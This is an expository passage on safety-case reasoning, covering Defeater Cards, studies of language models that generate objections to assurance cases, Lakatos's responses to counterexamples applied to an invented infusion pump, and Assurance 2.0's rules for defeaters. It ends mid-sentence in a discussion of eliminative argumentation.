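Many published objections are too vague to investigate. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, found several that amount to "unless it doesn't work". They propose that whoever raises an objection should fill in a form about it. To design the form, they reviewed 46 papers and listed 16 things that a record of an objection should contain, such as how somebody found it, what it assumes and what risk remains after a remedy. The resulting card has spaces for what the objection is, why it is important, who raised it, when and where it applies, how to respond, and its current status.

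This is how a reviewer might fill in a shortened card for the problem of gravity in the invented pump case.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The drug can flow with the motor stopped. This challenges the side claim that A to C cover every route to an overdose. |
| Why? | The sensor responds to excess flow by stopping the motor, which would not stop this flow. The patient could receive the whole bag. |
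| Who? | A ward nurse who has seen it happen, and an engineer who repeated it on a bench. |
| When? | When the clamp on the tube fails. Nobody has measured how often it does. |
| Where? | The clamp and tube, if the bag hangs above the patient. |
| How? | Add a valve that closes when the motor stops. The valve could itself stick open, so test how often it does. |
| Status | Open until the tests are complete. |

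The entry under "When?" is the most useful here because it shows what the engineers need to find out next. Somebody could start by searching the hospital's repair records for failed clamps.

A completed card can also help a reader find weaknesses in the proposed remedy. In an example from Gohar and colleagues, a drone flies beyond its pilot's sight and combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The card records that the sensors can disagree, for example because of radar clutter or a partly hidden object, and that the drone may then switch back and forth between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy, keeping the camera from pointing too close to the sun, would reduce glare but not radar clutter. The card also records that the drone could still miss an aircraft, and it leaves the objection open.

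Filling in cards takes time, and the people with the best objections may be the least willing to do it. If the QNX programmers had had to fill in a form about their worry, they might have kept quiet. It would be better to let anyone raise a doubt in a sentence and have the safety team complete the card later. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on the drone and on a system built from molecules, and published 12 more examples. They have not yet tested whether the cards help other people review a case.

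### Objections from language models

A long case has hundreds of parts, so researchers have tried using language models to search it for objections. Early work in 2024 included CoDefeater, a procedure that prompts a model to list objections, and experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. This work suggested that models could produce plausible objections, including some the researchers had not thought of.

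Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, argues that looking for objections is a relatively safe use for a model that makes mistakes. Suppose an engineer asks whether a car's automatic brakes work at night, and the model replies that they do because the car has infrared sensors. If the car has no such sensors, the engineer may become falsely confident in the brakes. But if the model invents an objection, the engineer only wastes time investigating it. A less direct danger is that an engineer who has answered 50 objections from a model may feel that the search is complete, although the model could have missed a serious one.

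Viger's team used a model-based tool to generate 171 objections to two safety cases, one for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and one for a car's adaptive cruise control. Reviewers judged that about 52% gave concrete information about what was wrong, where and why, and that about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing a safety case and added about 32% of its suggestions. They could leave out an objection that the case already answered, so the rest were not necessarily false alarms. People and the model each found objections that the other had missed. The practitioners found the tool especially useful for checking their work after a first attempt.

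Deciding which objections are good is harder than it appears from these percentages. Rohlinger and colleagues reanalysed the ratings from two of the reviewers, who had scored each part of an objection from 0 (missing) to 2 (specific and reasonable). In the cruise-control case, the two reviewers gave the same score to the "why" part of 42 out of 75 objections, or 56%. They would have agreed about 57% of the time by assigning the same mix of scores at random, because both gave most of the "why" parts a 2.

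Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The cruise-control explanations scored −0.02. The highest score across the three parts of the objections and the two safety cases was 0.44, for where the problem lay in the cruise-control case.

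Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to rate objections, using examples on which the reviewers had agreed. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.84. This score measures how well the program reproduces the reviewers' judgements, but those judgements could be wrong, since a specific, reasonable-sounding objection can still be false of the system.

In later work, researchers have asked models to review a whole case. Yu and colleagues gave four models four published assurance cases and asked them to apply four standard criteria, such as whether the evidence relates to the main claim. They tried three kinds of prompt and ran each combination five times, which produced 960 reviews. One of the researchers rated the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The models' average scores for informativeness ranged from 2.65 to 3.65 with a bare instruction, and from 1.1 to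 2.05 when the prompt also set out the steps of a review.

In one success, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that a case for a pain-relief pump claimed to have dealt with overdoses but offered no evidence. A much simpler program could have found this gap in the argument's form by looking for claims with no support. The models also made mistakes that such a program would not make: they referred to parts of the case that did not exist and failed to list all the duplicated labels when told to. They hardly agreed on how good the cases were. All four models were available by May 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

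Yu and colleagues could not calculate how many real flaws the models found or how many of their objections were false alarms, because no public set of safety cases comes with a list of its flaws. Other researchers have instead compared models' objections with ones that people had already written. In one study that Graydon and Lehman describe, researchers gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and human assessors judged that it fully matched more than half of the known defeaters. But those defeaters may have been in the model's training data. The method also does not count good objections that the human authors missed.

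Graydon and Lehman surveyed 14 works on using language models for assurance cases and concluded that none had shown the models to be effective. Most of the published cases were small academic examples, far simpler than what an aircraft manufacturer has to produce. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that automation will save much money, since the expensive part of a safety case is thinking about the system. Habli and colleagues suggest that safety cases may work partly by making engineers understand their systems better. If so, an engineer who only approves or rejects a model's objections could lose some of that benefit, even if all the objections were good. Practitioners can limit this loss by searching for objections themselves before using a model, as those in Viger's study preferred to do.

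Graydon and Lehman also suggest that if models have learned common patterns of objection, giving engineers a checklist of those patterns could be a cheaper alternative to using a model. Researchers could compare the two by planting flaws in a realistic safety case that no model has been trained on. One group of engineers would search it unaided, another with a checklist and a third with a model. The researchers could then count how many of the planted flaws each group found. Engineers who know the system would have to judge the remaining objections, since some might identify real flaws that nobody had planted.

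## How to answer a counterexample, after Lakatos's Proofs and Refutations

When a reviewer finds a good objection to a safety case, its author can withdraw the claim, narrow it, mend the argument or dispute the objection. Mathematicians face a similar choice when somebody finds a counterexample to a conjecture, a statement they believe but have not proved. Lakatos (1963) classified their responses in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a classroom dialogue about a formula for solids. The pupils have Greek letters for names, and many of their arguments come from real mathematicians, whom Lakatos identifies in footnotes.

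### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, such as a cube or a pyramid. Write V for the number of its vertices (corners), E for its edges and F for its faces. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed that many polyhedra satisfy

V − E + F = 2.

A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The pupils have tried to find exceptions and failed, so they conjecture that the formula holds for every polyhedron.

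The teacher offers a proof that goes back to the French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1811. The teacher imagines that the polyhedron is hollow, with a surface of thin rubber.

1. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. A cube leaves a network of 8 vertices, 12 edges and 5 faces, so V − E + F is now 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves V − E + F unchanged. The cube needs five diagonals, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
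3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex. Again V − E + F stays the same.

The last triangle has 3 vertices, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. So V − E + F must have been 1 for the whole flat network, and putting back the missing face makes it 2.

Each step relies on a lemma, which has the same job in a proof as a subclaim in a safety case:

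- **Lemma 1:** any polyhedron will stretch flat once we remove a face.
- **Lemma 2:** every diagonal splits a face in two.
- **Lemma 3:** removing a triangle takes away either one edge, or two edges and a vertex.

When the pupils question these lemmas, the teacher admits being unsure of them. Lakatos uses "proof" for a thought experiment that breaks a conjecture into lemmas, whether or not the lemmas are true. Such a proof may not establish its conclusion, but critics can test the three lemmas as well as the conjecture.

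### Three kinds of counterexample

The pupils soon find polyhedra that violate the formula. One is a hollow cube, which is a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. It also violates lemma 1, because removing a face from either cube leaves the other closed, and a closed cube cannot be stretched flat.

A picture frame also breaks lemma 1, because cutting out a face does not remove the tunnel through the middle. As one pupil explains, the polyhedra that satisfy lemma 1 are exactly those that would inflate into a ball, and a picture frame would inflate into a ring. A square frame with diagonal joints at the corners has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

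The crested cube is a small cube sitting in the middle of a larger cube's top. It has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, and 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. It stretches flat, so lemma 1 holds. But the exposed part of the large cube's top is a square ring, and a single cut from its inner edge to its outer edge leaves it in one piece, so lemma 2 fails.

An ordinary cube is a counterexample to lemma 3. If we remove a triangle from the middle of its flat network, we lose a face but no edges or vertices. The formula is still true of the cube, so the problem is only in the proof.

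Lakatos calls a case that contradicts the conjecture a global counterexample and a case that contradicts a lemma a local one. A case can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) sets out the repair for each combination.

| Counterexample | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Local only | A triangle in the middle of the cube's network | Replace the lemma with one that the case does not contradict |
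| Global and local | The hollow cube, picture frame and crested cube | Make the lemma a condition of the conclusion |
| Global only | A cylinder | Find the hidden lemma that the case contradicts, state it, and make it a condition |

Replacing a lemma can be hard because the new one may also be refuted. The teacher repairs lemma 3 by adding one word, so that we remove only *boundary* triangles. A pupil, Gamma, then removes the cube's triangles in an order whose eighth step removes two edges but no vertex, leaving two separate triangles. The teacher then claims only that some order works, and another pupil complains that the proof no longer explains how to find that order. According to Lakatos, the first proof that a suitable order always exists for polyhedra that satisfy lemma 1 dates from 1941, 130 years after Cauchy.

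The cylinder is Gamma's example too. It has three faces (the top, the bottom and the curved side), two circular edges and no vertices, so V − E + F = 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Despite its curved side, the cylinder meets every definition of a polyhedron that the class has adopted by then. Gamma argues that it breaks none of the lemmas. It will stretch flat without its top, and since it has no vertices, it has no diagonals that could fail to split a face. The proof relied on an assumption that nobody had stated as a lemma, namely that drawing diagonals would leave a network of triangles. Motterlini, in *Reconstructing Lakatos*, compares the search for such an assumption to examining the whole set-up of a failed physics experiment to find out what went wrong.

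### The pupils' responses

Gamma's first reaction to the hollow cube is to abandon the conjecture and start again, which Lakatos calls surrender. The teacher agrees that the conjecture is false as it stands but wants to keep the proof, because it may show what is true instead.

Delta prefers monster-barring, which means refusing to count the awkward case. Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface rather than a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. When Alpha joins two tetrahedra (triangular pyramids) along an edge, giving a single surface with V − E + F = 3, Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Delta answers the picture frame with another definition. Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. With each new definition, the conjecture keeps its wording but covers fewer solids.

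A pump manufacturer would be monster-barring if it dismissed an overdose by saying that the pump had not "delivered" the drug because gravity had moved it. People who disagree about a counterexample do need to agree on their terms, so Lakatos's teacher asks for a counterexample that satisfies even the strictest definition proposed. A reviewer can do the same by looking for overdoses that fit the manufacturer's own definition. The teacher also declines to rescue a lemma with a sentence starting "I meant", because that would hide the change to the lemma.

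In monster-adjustment, a pupil called Rho accepts the object as a polyhedron but describes it differently. The example is a spiky solid that Johannes Kepler called an urchin. If its faces are 12 five-pointed stars, then V − E + F = 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. Rho instead counts 60 triangular faces, which gives 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. Similarly, a manufacturer might say that a recorded overdose was two correct doses that the hospital's log had combined. That could be true, but the manufacturer would need evidence other than its confidence in the pump.

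Beta accepts the counterexamples as exceptions and restricts the conjecture to avoid them. This is exception-barring, and Pease and Aberdein (2011), in *Five Theories of Reasoning*, describe the logic of its two versions. Let P(x) mean that x is a polyhedron and Q(x) that x satisfies the formula. The conjecture is

∀x (P(x) → Q(x)),

or "for every x, if x is a polyhedron, then x satisfies the formula". In piecemeal exclusion, Beta finds a property C₁ that the exceptions share, such as having a cavity, and excludes everything that has it:

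∀x (P(x) ∧ ¬C₁(x) → Q(x)).

In strategic withdrawal, Beta finds a property C₂ that the successful cases share, such as being convex (having no dents or holes), and keeps only what has it:

∀x (P(x) ∧ C₂(x) → Q(x)).

Excluding the known kinds of failure sometimes gives the same result as restricting a conjecture to a feature its successes share. The conjecture that every positive whole number has an even number of divisors is false for 1, 4, 9 and 16. We could exclude square numbers because these failures are all square, or restrict the conjecture to non-square numbers because the successes (2, 3, 5, 6) are all non-square. With polyhedra, excluding solids with cavities gives a different result from keeping only convex solids, because many solids without cavities are not convex.

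The teacher objects that Beta cannot know that the list of exceptions is complete. Simon Lhuilier published such a list in 1812–13, and both he and his editor thought it was complete, but about 20 years later another mathematician noticed the joined tetrahedra. Restricting the formula to convex solids excludes too much, since an L-shaped block satisfies the formula, and too little, since a cylinder is convex but doesn't satisfy it. Beta chose both restrictions without asking why the proof had failed.

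In lemma-incorporation, the teacher takes the restriction from the proof. The picture frame breaks lemma 1, so the teacher calls a polyhedron "simple" if it satisfies lemma 1 and restricts the conjecture to simple polyhedra. After the crested cube, the teacher adds that a diagonal must split any face in two. The philosopher Gregory Currie writes the result as

∀x (P′(x) → Q(x)),

where P′(x) means that x satisfies all the premises of the proof. Each condition now has a reason behind it, because removing it would make a particular step fail.

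The new theorem still leaves out some polyhedra that satisfy the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a cube with a square hole drilled through it. The cube has a tunnel and two ring-shaped faces, so it fails lemmas 1 and 2, yet V − E + F = 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The tunnel lowers the total by 2 and each ring raises it by 1, so the effects cancel. A case that fails a condition of the theorem may therefore still satisfy its conclusion, although the proof gives no reason to think so.

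The full method, which Lakatos calls proofs and refutations, adds a deliberate search for counterexamples. The mathematician takes each lemma, looks for an object that would break it, and checks whether that object also breaks the conjecture. If a global counterexample seems to break no lemma, the mathematician looks for a hidden lemma that it does break. The mathematician then makes the appropriate repair, tests the new version, and checks which other proofs depend on the failed lemma and what people have concluded from the refuted conjecture. A pump manufacturer should likewise check which of its other products rely on an assumption that has failed.

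The pupils disagree about how many lemmas to turn into conditions. Delta would include them all, but Alpha points out that some are trivial, such as the lemma that triangles have three edges. They agree to leave out whatever follows from obvious truths or from conditions they have already stated. The author of a safety case must also decide which assumptions to state, and what seems obvious to an engineer may not be obvious to a nurse.

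### Three counterexamples to the pump case

The top claim about the invented pump allows one overdose (more than 110% of the prescribed dose) per 100,000 hours of use, so a single overdose does not refute it, whereas a single picture frame refutes Euler's conjecture. Suppose each of the following happens often enough to matter.

The flow sensor takes 5 seconds to stop the motor, so subclaim B, which allows 2 seconds, is false. But this counterexample is only local, because the top claim still holds. Every dose on these wards takes at least a minute, and a faulty motor runs at no more than twice its normal speed. At worst, the pump runs normally for 55 seconds and at double speed for 5, so the patient receives 65/60 of the dose, or about 108%.

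The author should replace B with the subclaim that the sensor stops the motor before the patient receives 10% more than the intended dose. If the motor can at most double its speed, the sensor must respond within a tenth of the intended delivery time. This allows 6 seconds for a one-minute dose but only 1 second for the ten-second dose described earlier, so the original 2 seconds was too slow. The repair depends on a new assumption about the motor's speed. If the speed could triple, the patient would receive 70/60 of the dose, or about 117%. The author also needs to find out why the sensor was faster on the bench than on the wards, since the answer may affect other evidence.

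Bags of drugs that staff mix by hand have no barcode. A nurse types in the wrong dose for one of these bags, nothing catches the mistake, and the patient gets an overdose. This counterexample is both global and local, because it contradicts the top claim and also subclaim C, that a barcode check catches wrong entries. The author can restrict the top claim to infusions for which the pump has scanned the bag's own barcode, which is the requirement missing from C.

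The problem on the Defeater Card is a **global-only** counterexample. After a clamp fails, gravity siphons the drug into the patient even with the motor stopped. A, B and C can all be true when this happens. The hidden lemma is "no motor, no flow".

Writing this lemma into the case does not make it true. In mathematics, the author could add it as a condition and have a correct theorem. For the pump, the result would be "if no drug flows while the motor is stopped, overdoses are rare", and a nurse cannot know whether that condition will hold tonight. The exception-barrer's retreat to a safe-looking class would also fail. If the manufacturer limited the claim to hour-long infusions of drugs with barcodes, those bags could still empty by gravity, just as the cylinder was still a problem for convex polyhedra.

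### When narrowing the claim is honest

Restricting the top claim to bags with barcodes is honest if people's use of the pump is restricted in the same way. The software could keep the motor off until a barcode is scanned. A nurse in a hurry might scan the label from another bag, so the hospital would also need to check the logs for labels that appear too often. If the restriction appears only in the manual, nurses may keep using the pump for hand-mixed drugs, and patients could continue to get overdoses even though the narrower claim is true.

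An enforced condition also reduces what the pump can be used for. If it rules out hand-mixed infusions, and these are a fifth of the total, the hospital must deliver them some other way, perhaps by a method that causes more overdoses than the pump did. Five conditions that each exclude a different tenth of the pump's intended uses would leave only half. A regulator should therefore ask how much of the intended use the claim still covers.

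At the extreme, the claim becomes "the pump is safe in all safe uses". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the mathematical equivalent, that V − E + F = 2 for all polyhedra for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample could refute either statement, and neither would help anyone make a decision.

A good test is whether someone could check the condition without knowing the outcome. We can find out whether a polyhedron can be stretched flat without counting its vertices, and a nurse can see whether a bag has a barcode before starting the pump. "When used correctly" passes this test only if the manufacturer defined correct use in advance. If the manufacturer decides after each overdose that the nurse must have done something wrong, the phrase only means "when nothing goes wrong".

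Excluding a single case by name also deserves suspicion. Pease and Aberdein note that mathematicians readily say that all primes except 2 are odd, but would investigate a theorem with one arbitrary exception. If a manufacturer excluded the pump on Ward 6 from its overdose figures, a reviewer should ask what was different about that pump.

### Changing the system until the lemma is true

An engineer can answer a counterexample by changing the design, because the aim is a safe pump, not the truth about one particular design. If "no motor, no flow" is false, the engineer can add a valve that closes when the motor stops. A mathematician cannot make a picture frame stretch flat in the same way, because filling in the tunnel would produce a different polyhedron and the original frame would still be a counterexample.

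The other two lemmas have similar remedies. A faster sensor could make the original subclaim B true, and the pharmacy could print barcodes for hand-mixed bags. Printing barcodes changes the hospital's procedures rather than the pump, but those procedures are part of the system whose safety is in question. Unlike narrowing the claim, these changes let the hospital keep using the pump for all its patients.

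The engineer then has to test the changed system. Suppose a clamp fails and, without the valve, a bag empties once in 20,000 hours, which is five times the permitted rate of overdoses. Tests show that the valve sticks open one time in 100. If the two parts fail independently, they will fail together about once in 2 million hours, well within the limit. But perhaps dried drug can jam both. If the valve sticks in half the cases in which the clamp has failed, a bag will empty once in 40,000 hours, and the top claim is still false.

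The valve could also stick shut and deprive a patient of a drug, which the top claim would not reveal. And some of the old evidence may no longer apply, for example if the valve alters the flow that the sensor measures. A manufacturer that keeps making changes may end up with a long series of patches, which Lakatos's later work on research programmes offers a way to judge.

Some of these responses correct the document without protecting patients. Replacing subclaim B with a more accurate one improves the argument but doesn't change the pump, which is acceptable because the top claim was true all along. With siphoning and hand-mixed drugs, patients are getting overdoses, so someone has to change the pumps already in use (by fitting a new valve, for example), enforce a restriction on their use or take them off the wards.

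### Counterexamples and defeaters

Pease and Aberdein connect these counterexamples with Pollock's two kinds of defeater. A global counterexample is a rebutting defeater for the conclusion, and a local one is an undercutting defeater for some step towards it. Hand-mixed drugs are both kinds of defeater, since the overdoses count against the top claim and the missing barcodes remove subclaim C's support for it.

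As with the ten-second dose, the label depends on which claim we consider. The slow sensor undercuts the argument for the top claim but rebuts subclaim B. Reviewers can avoid confusion by recording which claim or step an objection attacks.

Undermining defeaters do not fit this scheme. The report on the outdated sensor is poor evidence for subclaim B, but nobody has found a case in which B is false, so there is no counterexample of any kind. When Gamma is merely suspicious of lemma 3, the teacher replies, "Suspicion is not criticism." But a well-founded suspicion counts in a safety review, because the author is supposed to provide evidence that the pump is safe.

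The pupils also argue about whether a counterexample can be global only. Alpha thinks that whatever refutes the conclusion must also refute a lemma, even if nobody has stated it yet. Gamma accuses Alpha of inventing lemmas just so that the cylinder can refute them. In the pump case, no counterexample can be global only, because A, B, C and the side claim together imply the top claim. If the top claim is false, at least one of those four must be false too. Siphoning makes the side claim false, but from this the author learns only that the case has missed some route, and still has to identify the specific assumption about the motor.

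Pease and Aberdein doubt that Alpha's principle holds outside mathematics. They cite a story about a British education minister who argued for spending more on nursery schools. The Chief Secretary called the arguments unanswerable and refused anyway. If the steps of a safety argument support their conclusions without guaranteeing them, every premise could be true and the top claim still false. Overdose records would then refute the top claim without identifying any faulty premise. This is a practical reason to want conclusive steps, as Rushby does.

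They also set out the polyhedron argument in Stephen Toulmin's layout, where a general rule justifies the step from data to a claim and "unless" introduces exceptions. In Toulmin's example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so he is presumably a British subject, unless both his parents were aliens. Similarly, V − E + F is presumably 2 for a given polyhedron, unless it has a cavity.

"Unless" can mean that the conclusion is false in the exceptional case, or only that the rule does not apply there, so Harry might have become British by naturalisation even if his parents were aliens. If a claim about a pump holds "except with hand-mixed drugs", a reader needs to know whether these drugs have caused more overdoses or whether nobody has studied them.

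Pease's earlier doctoral thesis was on a computational model of Lakatos-style reasoning. In their joint paper, Pease and Aberdein found that almost all the patterns in a standard catalogue of arguments end by accepting or rejecting a conclusion and give no advice on how to repair it. They therefore wrote new patterns for the three repairs. If a case contradicts both the premise L and the conclusion P, the author replaces P with "if L, then P". If it contradicts only L, the author finds the class X of cases in which L fails and replaces L with "L, except in X". If it contradicts only P, the author finds an unstated assumption that the case violates, adds it to a premise and makes it a condition of P.

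The rule for a case that contradicts only L needs a further check that the weaker premise still supports the conclusion. "The sensor stops the motor within 2 seconds, except when it is slow" is true but does not support the top claim. The new version of subclaim B works because it limits the excess dose, which is what the top claim is about.

Pease and Aberdein suggest a fourth kind of case, which contradicts nothing but is not what anyone had in mind. Their example is an open beaker, which nobody would call a polyhedron. By their count it has no vertices, two edges and four faces, so it satisfies the formula (0 − 2 + 4 = 2). The pump that never delivers anything satisfies the top claim in the same unhelpful way.

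### Whether the polyhedron story generalises

Lakatos describes the dialogue as a "distilled" history, with the real history in the footnotes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics questioned whether such reconstructions are history. At one point a pupil makes a historical claim that is false, according to its footnote. Pease and Aberdein suspect that Lakatos made up the cylinder, because it has no historical footnote. If so, mathematicians did not have to deal with the dialogue's main example of a global-only counterexample.

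Lakatos's second example has a firmer basis in history. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that if a series of continuous functions converges, its sum is also continuous. Joseph Fourier had already found a series that seemed to contradict this:

cos *x* − ⅓ cos 3*x* + ⅕ cos 5*x* − …

Every term is a smooth wave, but the sum jumps from one value to another. In 1847 Philipp Seidel found the hidden assumption, now called uniform convergence, that for any desired accuracy the same number of terms is enough at every point. But Pease and Aberdein report that Lakatos later thought Cauchy's proof was correct and that Cauchy had used a different concept of number.

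Two episodes cannot show that the method works better than its rivals, even in mathematics. Lakatos also limits its scope through the teacher, who says that proofs improve conjectures mainly in young, growing theories. In a mature theory, the theorem may be the same as the original conjecture. By analogy, the method may help more with a new kind of system, whose engineers are still working out what to claim, than with a familiar one.

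Lakatos's ranking of the responses carries over less well to safety arguments. According to Pease and Aberdein, he thought surrender the least productive response. Cauchy's false theorem did little harm in the 26 years it took to find the hidden assumption in his proof, but a hospital whose pumps are causing unexplained overdoses should take them off the wards before looking for the hidden assumption in their safety argument.

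## Recording objections and working out what still stands

A safety case changes as its author answers objections. Someone who reads it later may need to know which objections led to changes, which were mistaken and which are still unanswered. Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed from the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, includes a way to record this and rules for working out which claims still have support.

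### From doubt to decision

A reviewer records a doubt by adding it to the diagram with an arrow to the part it concerns. If somebody develops the doubt into a defeater, it gets its own argument and evidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a subcase.

In the invented pump case, the nurse's report that gravity can empty a drug bag begins as a doubt about the side claim. An engineer then investigates, and there are three possible outcomes:

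- **Sustained:** the engineer reproduces the problem on a bench, so the objection is correct. The manufacturer must change the safety case and probably the pump.
- **Refuted:** the engineer shows that the objection is false, for example because the nurse was remembering a different pump. The original case stands.
- **Residual risk:** the manufacturer leaves the objection unrefuted and explains in writing why the risk is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, give the example of a system designed to survive two faults. Three faults could still occur, but the developers may judge this unlikely enough to accept.

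Suppose the engineer sustains the objection and the manufacturer adds a valve that closes when the motor stops. The objection no longer applies, but deleting it would also delete the reason for the valve, and somebody cutting costs might later remove the valve. Assurance 2.0 therefore keeps the old objection as commentary, which does not affect the assessment of the case. The objection may be hard to understand next to the new design, so Bloomfield and colleagues advise adding a description of the original problem and its solution.

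They keep refuted objections too, so that later readers with the same doubt can see the answer. People disagree about whether evaluators should see this commentary. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar, who says an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate". But evaluators may want to know whether the developers considered other points of view. The software for Assurance 2.0 can hide or show the commentary, so evaluators could read the finished argument first, write down their own objections, and then compare them with the developers' record.

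### Three values and how they spread

Each claim in the case has the value true, false or unsupported. "True" means only that the argument beneath the claim is complete and has no open objections. Even a claim that rests on a sales brochure counts as true until somebody attaches a defeater.

| Part of the case | Value |
|---|---|
| An assumption with a justification | True |
| A claim with nothing beneath it | Unsupported |
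| A defeater accepted as a residual risk | False |
| A claim about what the evidence is | True if the evidence is attached; otherwise unsupported |
| A claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly supports it, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it; otherwise unsupported |
| A claim that depends on several subclaims | True if all the subclaims and any side claim are true; otherwise unsupported |
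| A claim with an ordinary defeater attached | Unsupported, unless the defeater is false, in which case the defeater has no effect |

The values spread upwards from the evidence to the top claim. An objection accepted as a residual risk counts as false so that it no longer blocks the case, even though nobody has shown it to be wrong. A reader who sees the top claim marked "true" should therefore also read the list of accepted risks.

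A false subclaim makes the claim above it unsupported rather than false. In the pump case, the three subclaims and the side claim together imply the top claim, but if subclaim B is false, we cannot conclude that the top claim is false. Concluding this would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent, inferring "if not P, then not Q" from "if P, then Q". The slow sensor in the previous section made B false, and the top claim lost its support but was still true.

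A true defeater also makes the claim it targets unsupported rather than false, because a defeater need not contradict the claim. For example, the report on the outdated sensor leaves subclaim B without evidence but does not contradict it.

A claim is unsupported while a doubt about it remains uninvestigated, however much evidence the claim has. A case cannot be indefeasible while an objection is unanswered. When a claim is unsupported, readers have to check the value of the defeater (the recorded doubt) to see what to do next. If the defeater is true, somebody must revise the case, and if it is unsupported, somebody must finish investigating it.

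This rule lets any reviewer delay a case by writing one sentence. The delay could be long if a language model generated the objections. Viger, Murphy and colleagues report that developers confirmed 25% of the 171 model-generated objections mentioned earlier, which concerned two safety cases, as reasonable doubts or errors. If someone had added all 171 as doubts, the developers would have had to deal with about 128 unconfirmed objections before both cases could close. It would be sensible to screen such objections first, because the rules depend on a person having already judged each defeater relevant, and the software does not check this.

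Another limitation is that values spread only upwards. Suppose a reviewer objects that "overdose" should include the right dose given too quickly. The top claim becomes unsupported, but the subclaims keep their values even though they may now be about the wrong thing. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that doubt could reasonably spread downwards too, but know of no undisputed rule for it.

### The electric light

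Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they question part of the case without necessarily contradicting it. An **exact defeater** is the negation of the claim it points to, so exactly one of the two is true. If the defeater is unsupported, so is the claim. An exact defeater is a step in the argument, rather than a comment on it like an exploratory defeater, and it replaces any other argument for the claim.

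Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate both kinds with a newly installed electric light. The top claim is that the light is OK. Its subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and the side claim is that these are the only things to consider. Suppose all four have good support, so the top claim is true.

A reviewer now attaches an exploratory defeater to the side claim, saying that the three subclaims are not enough because a light that works today may soon fail. The reviewer gives three reasons: the bulb may soon wear out, the switch may soon fail, and the wiring may soon fail. Any one of these would sustain the objection, so the reviewer joins them with "or". A claim supported in this way is true if at least one of its subclaims and any side claim are true, and otherwise it is unsupported.

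The developer answers the first reason with a second-level defeater, which is a defeater aimed at another defeater or its subcase. This one is the claim that the bulb has a long life, and the developer marks it as exact. Either an LED bulb or a label rating of 10,000 hours could support the claim, and the evidence shows that the bulb is an LED. Nobody has investigated what will happen to the switch or the wiring.

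| Node | Value | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The bulb is an LED | True | The evidence is attached |
| The bulb has a long life (exact defeater) | True | One of its two alternatives is true |
| The bulb works now but will soon wear out | False | Its exact defeater is true |
| The switch works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated it |
| The wiring works now but will soon fail | Unsupported | Nobody has investigated it |
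| The three subclaims are not enough (exploratory defeater) | Unsupported | None of its three reasons is true |
| Only the bulb, switch and wiring matter (side claim) | Unsupported | It has an open defeater |
| The light is OK (top claim) | Unsupported | Its side claim is unsupported |

The developer has disposed of one reason, but the other two still keep the case open.

The exact defeater needs a written justification, because the software accepts the author's claim that two statements are opposites without checking it. "Has a long life" and "works now but will soon wear out" are opposites here only because the main argument has already established that the bulb works. A bulb that is already broken fits neither description.

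An exploratory defeater would not have eliminated the first reason. If the developer had said only that the reviewer's figures for bulb life were unreliable, that reason would have become unsupported rather than false and would still have kept the case open. Answering just "no, it won't wear out" would not have helped either, because it adds nothing to the original disagreement. The evidence about the LED gives the developer a new argument.

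The best response to the reviewer is to revise the top claim to say that the light works now and will keep working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The new case has one branch for the present and one for the future. In the future branch, the reviewer's three reasons become positive subclaims that the bulb, switch and wiring will last, now joined by "and" because the light needs all three. The developer can then mark the defeater as addressed. Bloomfield and colleagues say that in practice they would have skipped most of these steps, accepted straight away that a light can fail in the near future, and revised the case.

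### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers put an exact defeater, "the system is unsafe", at the top of the whole case and try to refute every reason it might be true. This method is now called eliminative argumentation. The idea goes back to the philosopher Francis Bacon, who in 1620 proposed establishing a scientific theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. Goodenough and colleagues took the idea from modern accounts by L. Jonathan Cohen and David Schum and applied it to engineering.

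Eliminative arguments branch by "or" because one serious problem can make a system unsafe. Suppose a car has two brake circuits and either can stop it. A positive argument must show that the car is safe with both circuits working, with only the first working, and with only the second working. It has to cover all three because nobody knows in advance which circuit will fail, and two working circuits might interfere with each other. Call these claims X, Y and Z. The denial of all three together is

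¬(X ∧ Y ∧ Z), which is equivalent to ¬X ∨ ¬Y ∨ ¬Z,

where ∨ means "or". The engineer then has to refute all three of the claims on the right.

Even that is not enough unless the list of reasons is complete. Write U for "the system is unsafe" and R₁ to Rₙ for the reasons. The "or" step asserts that

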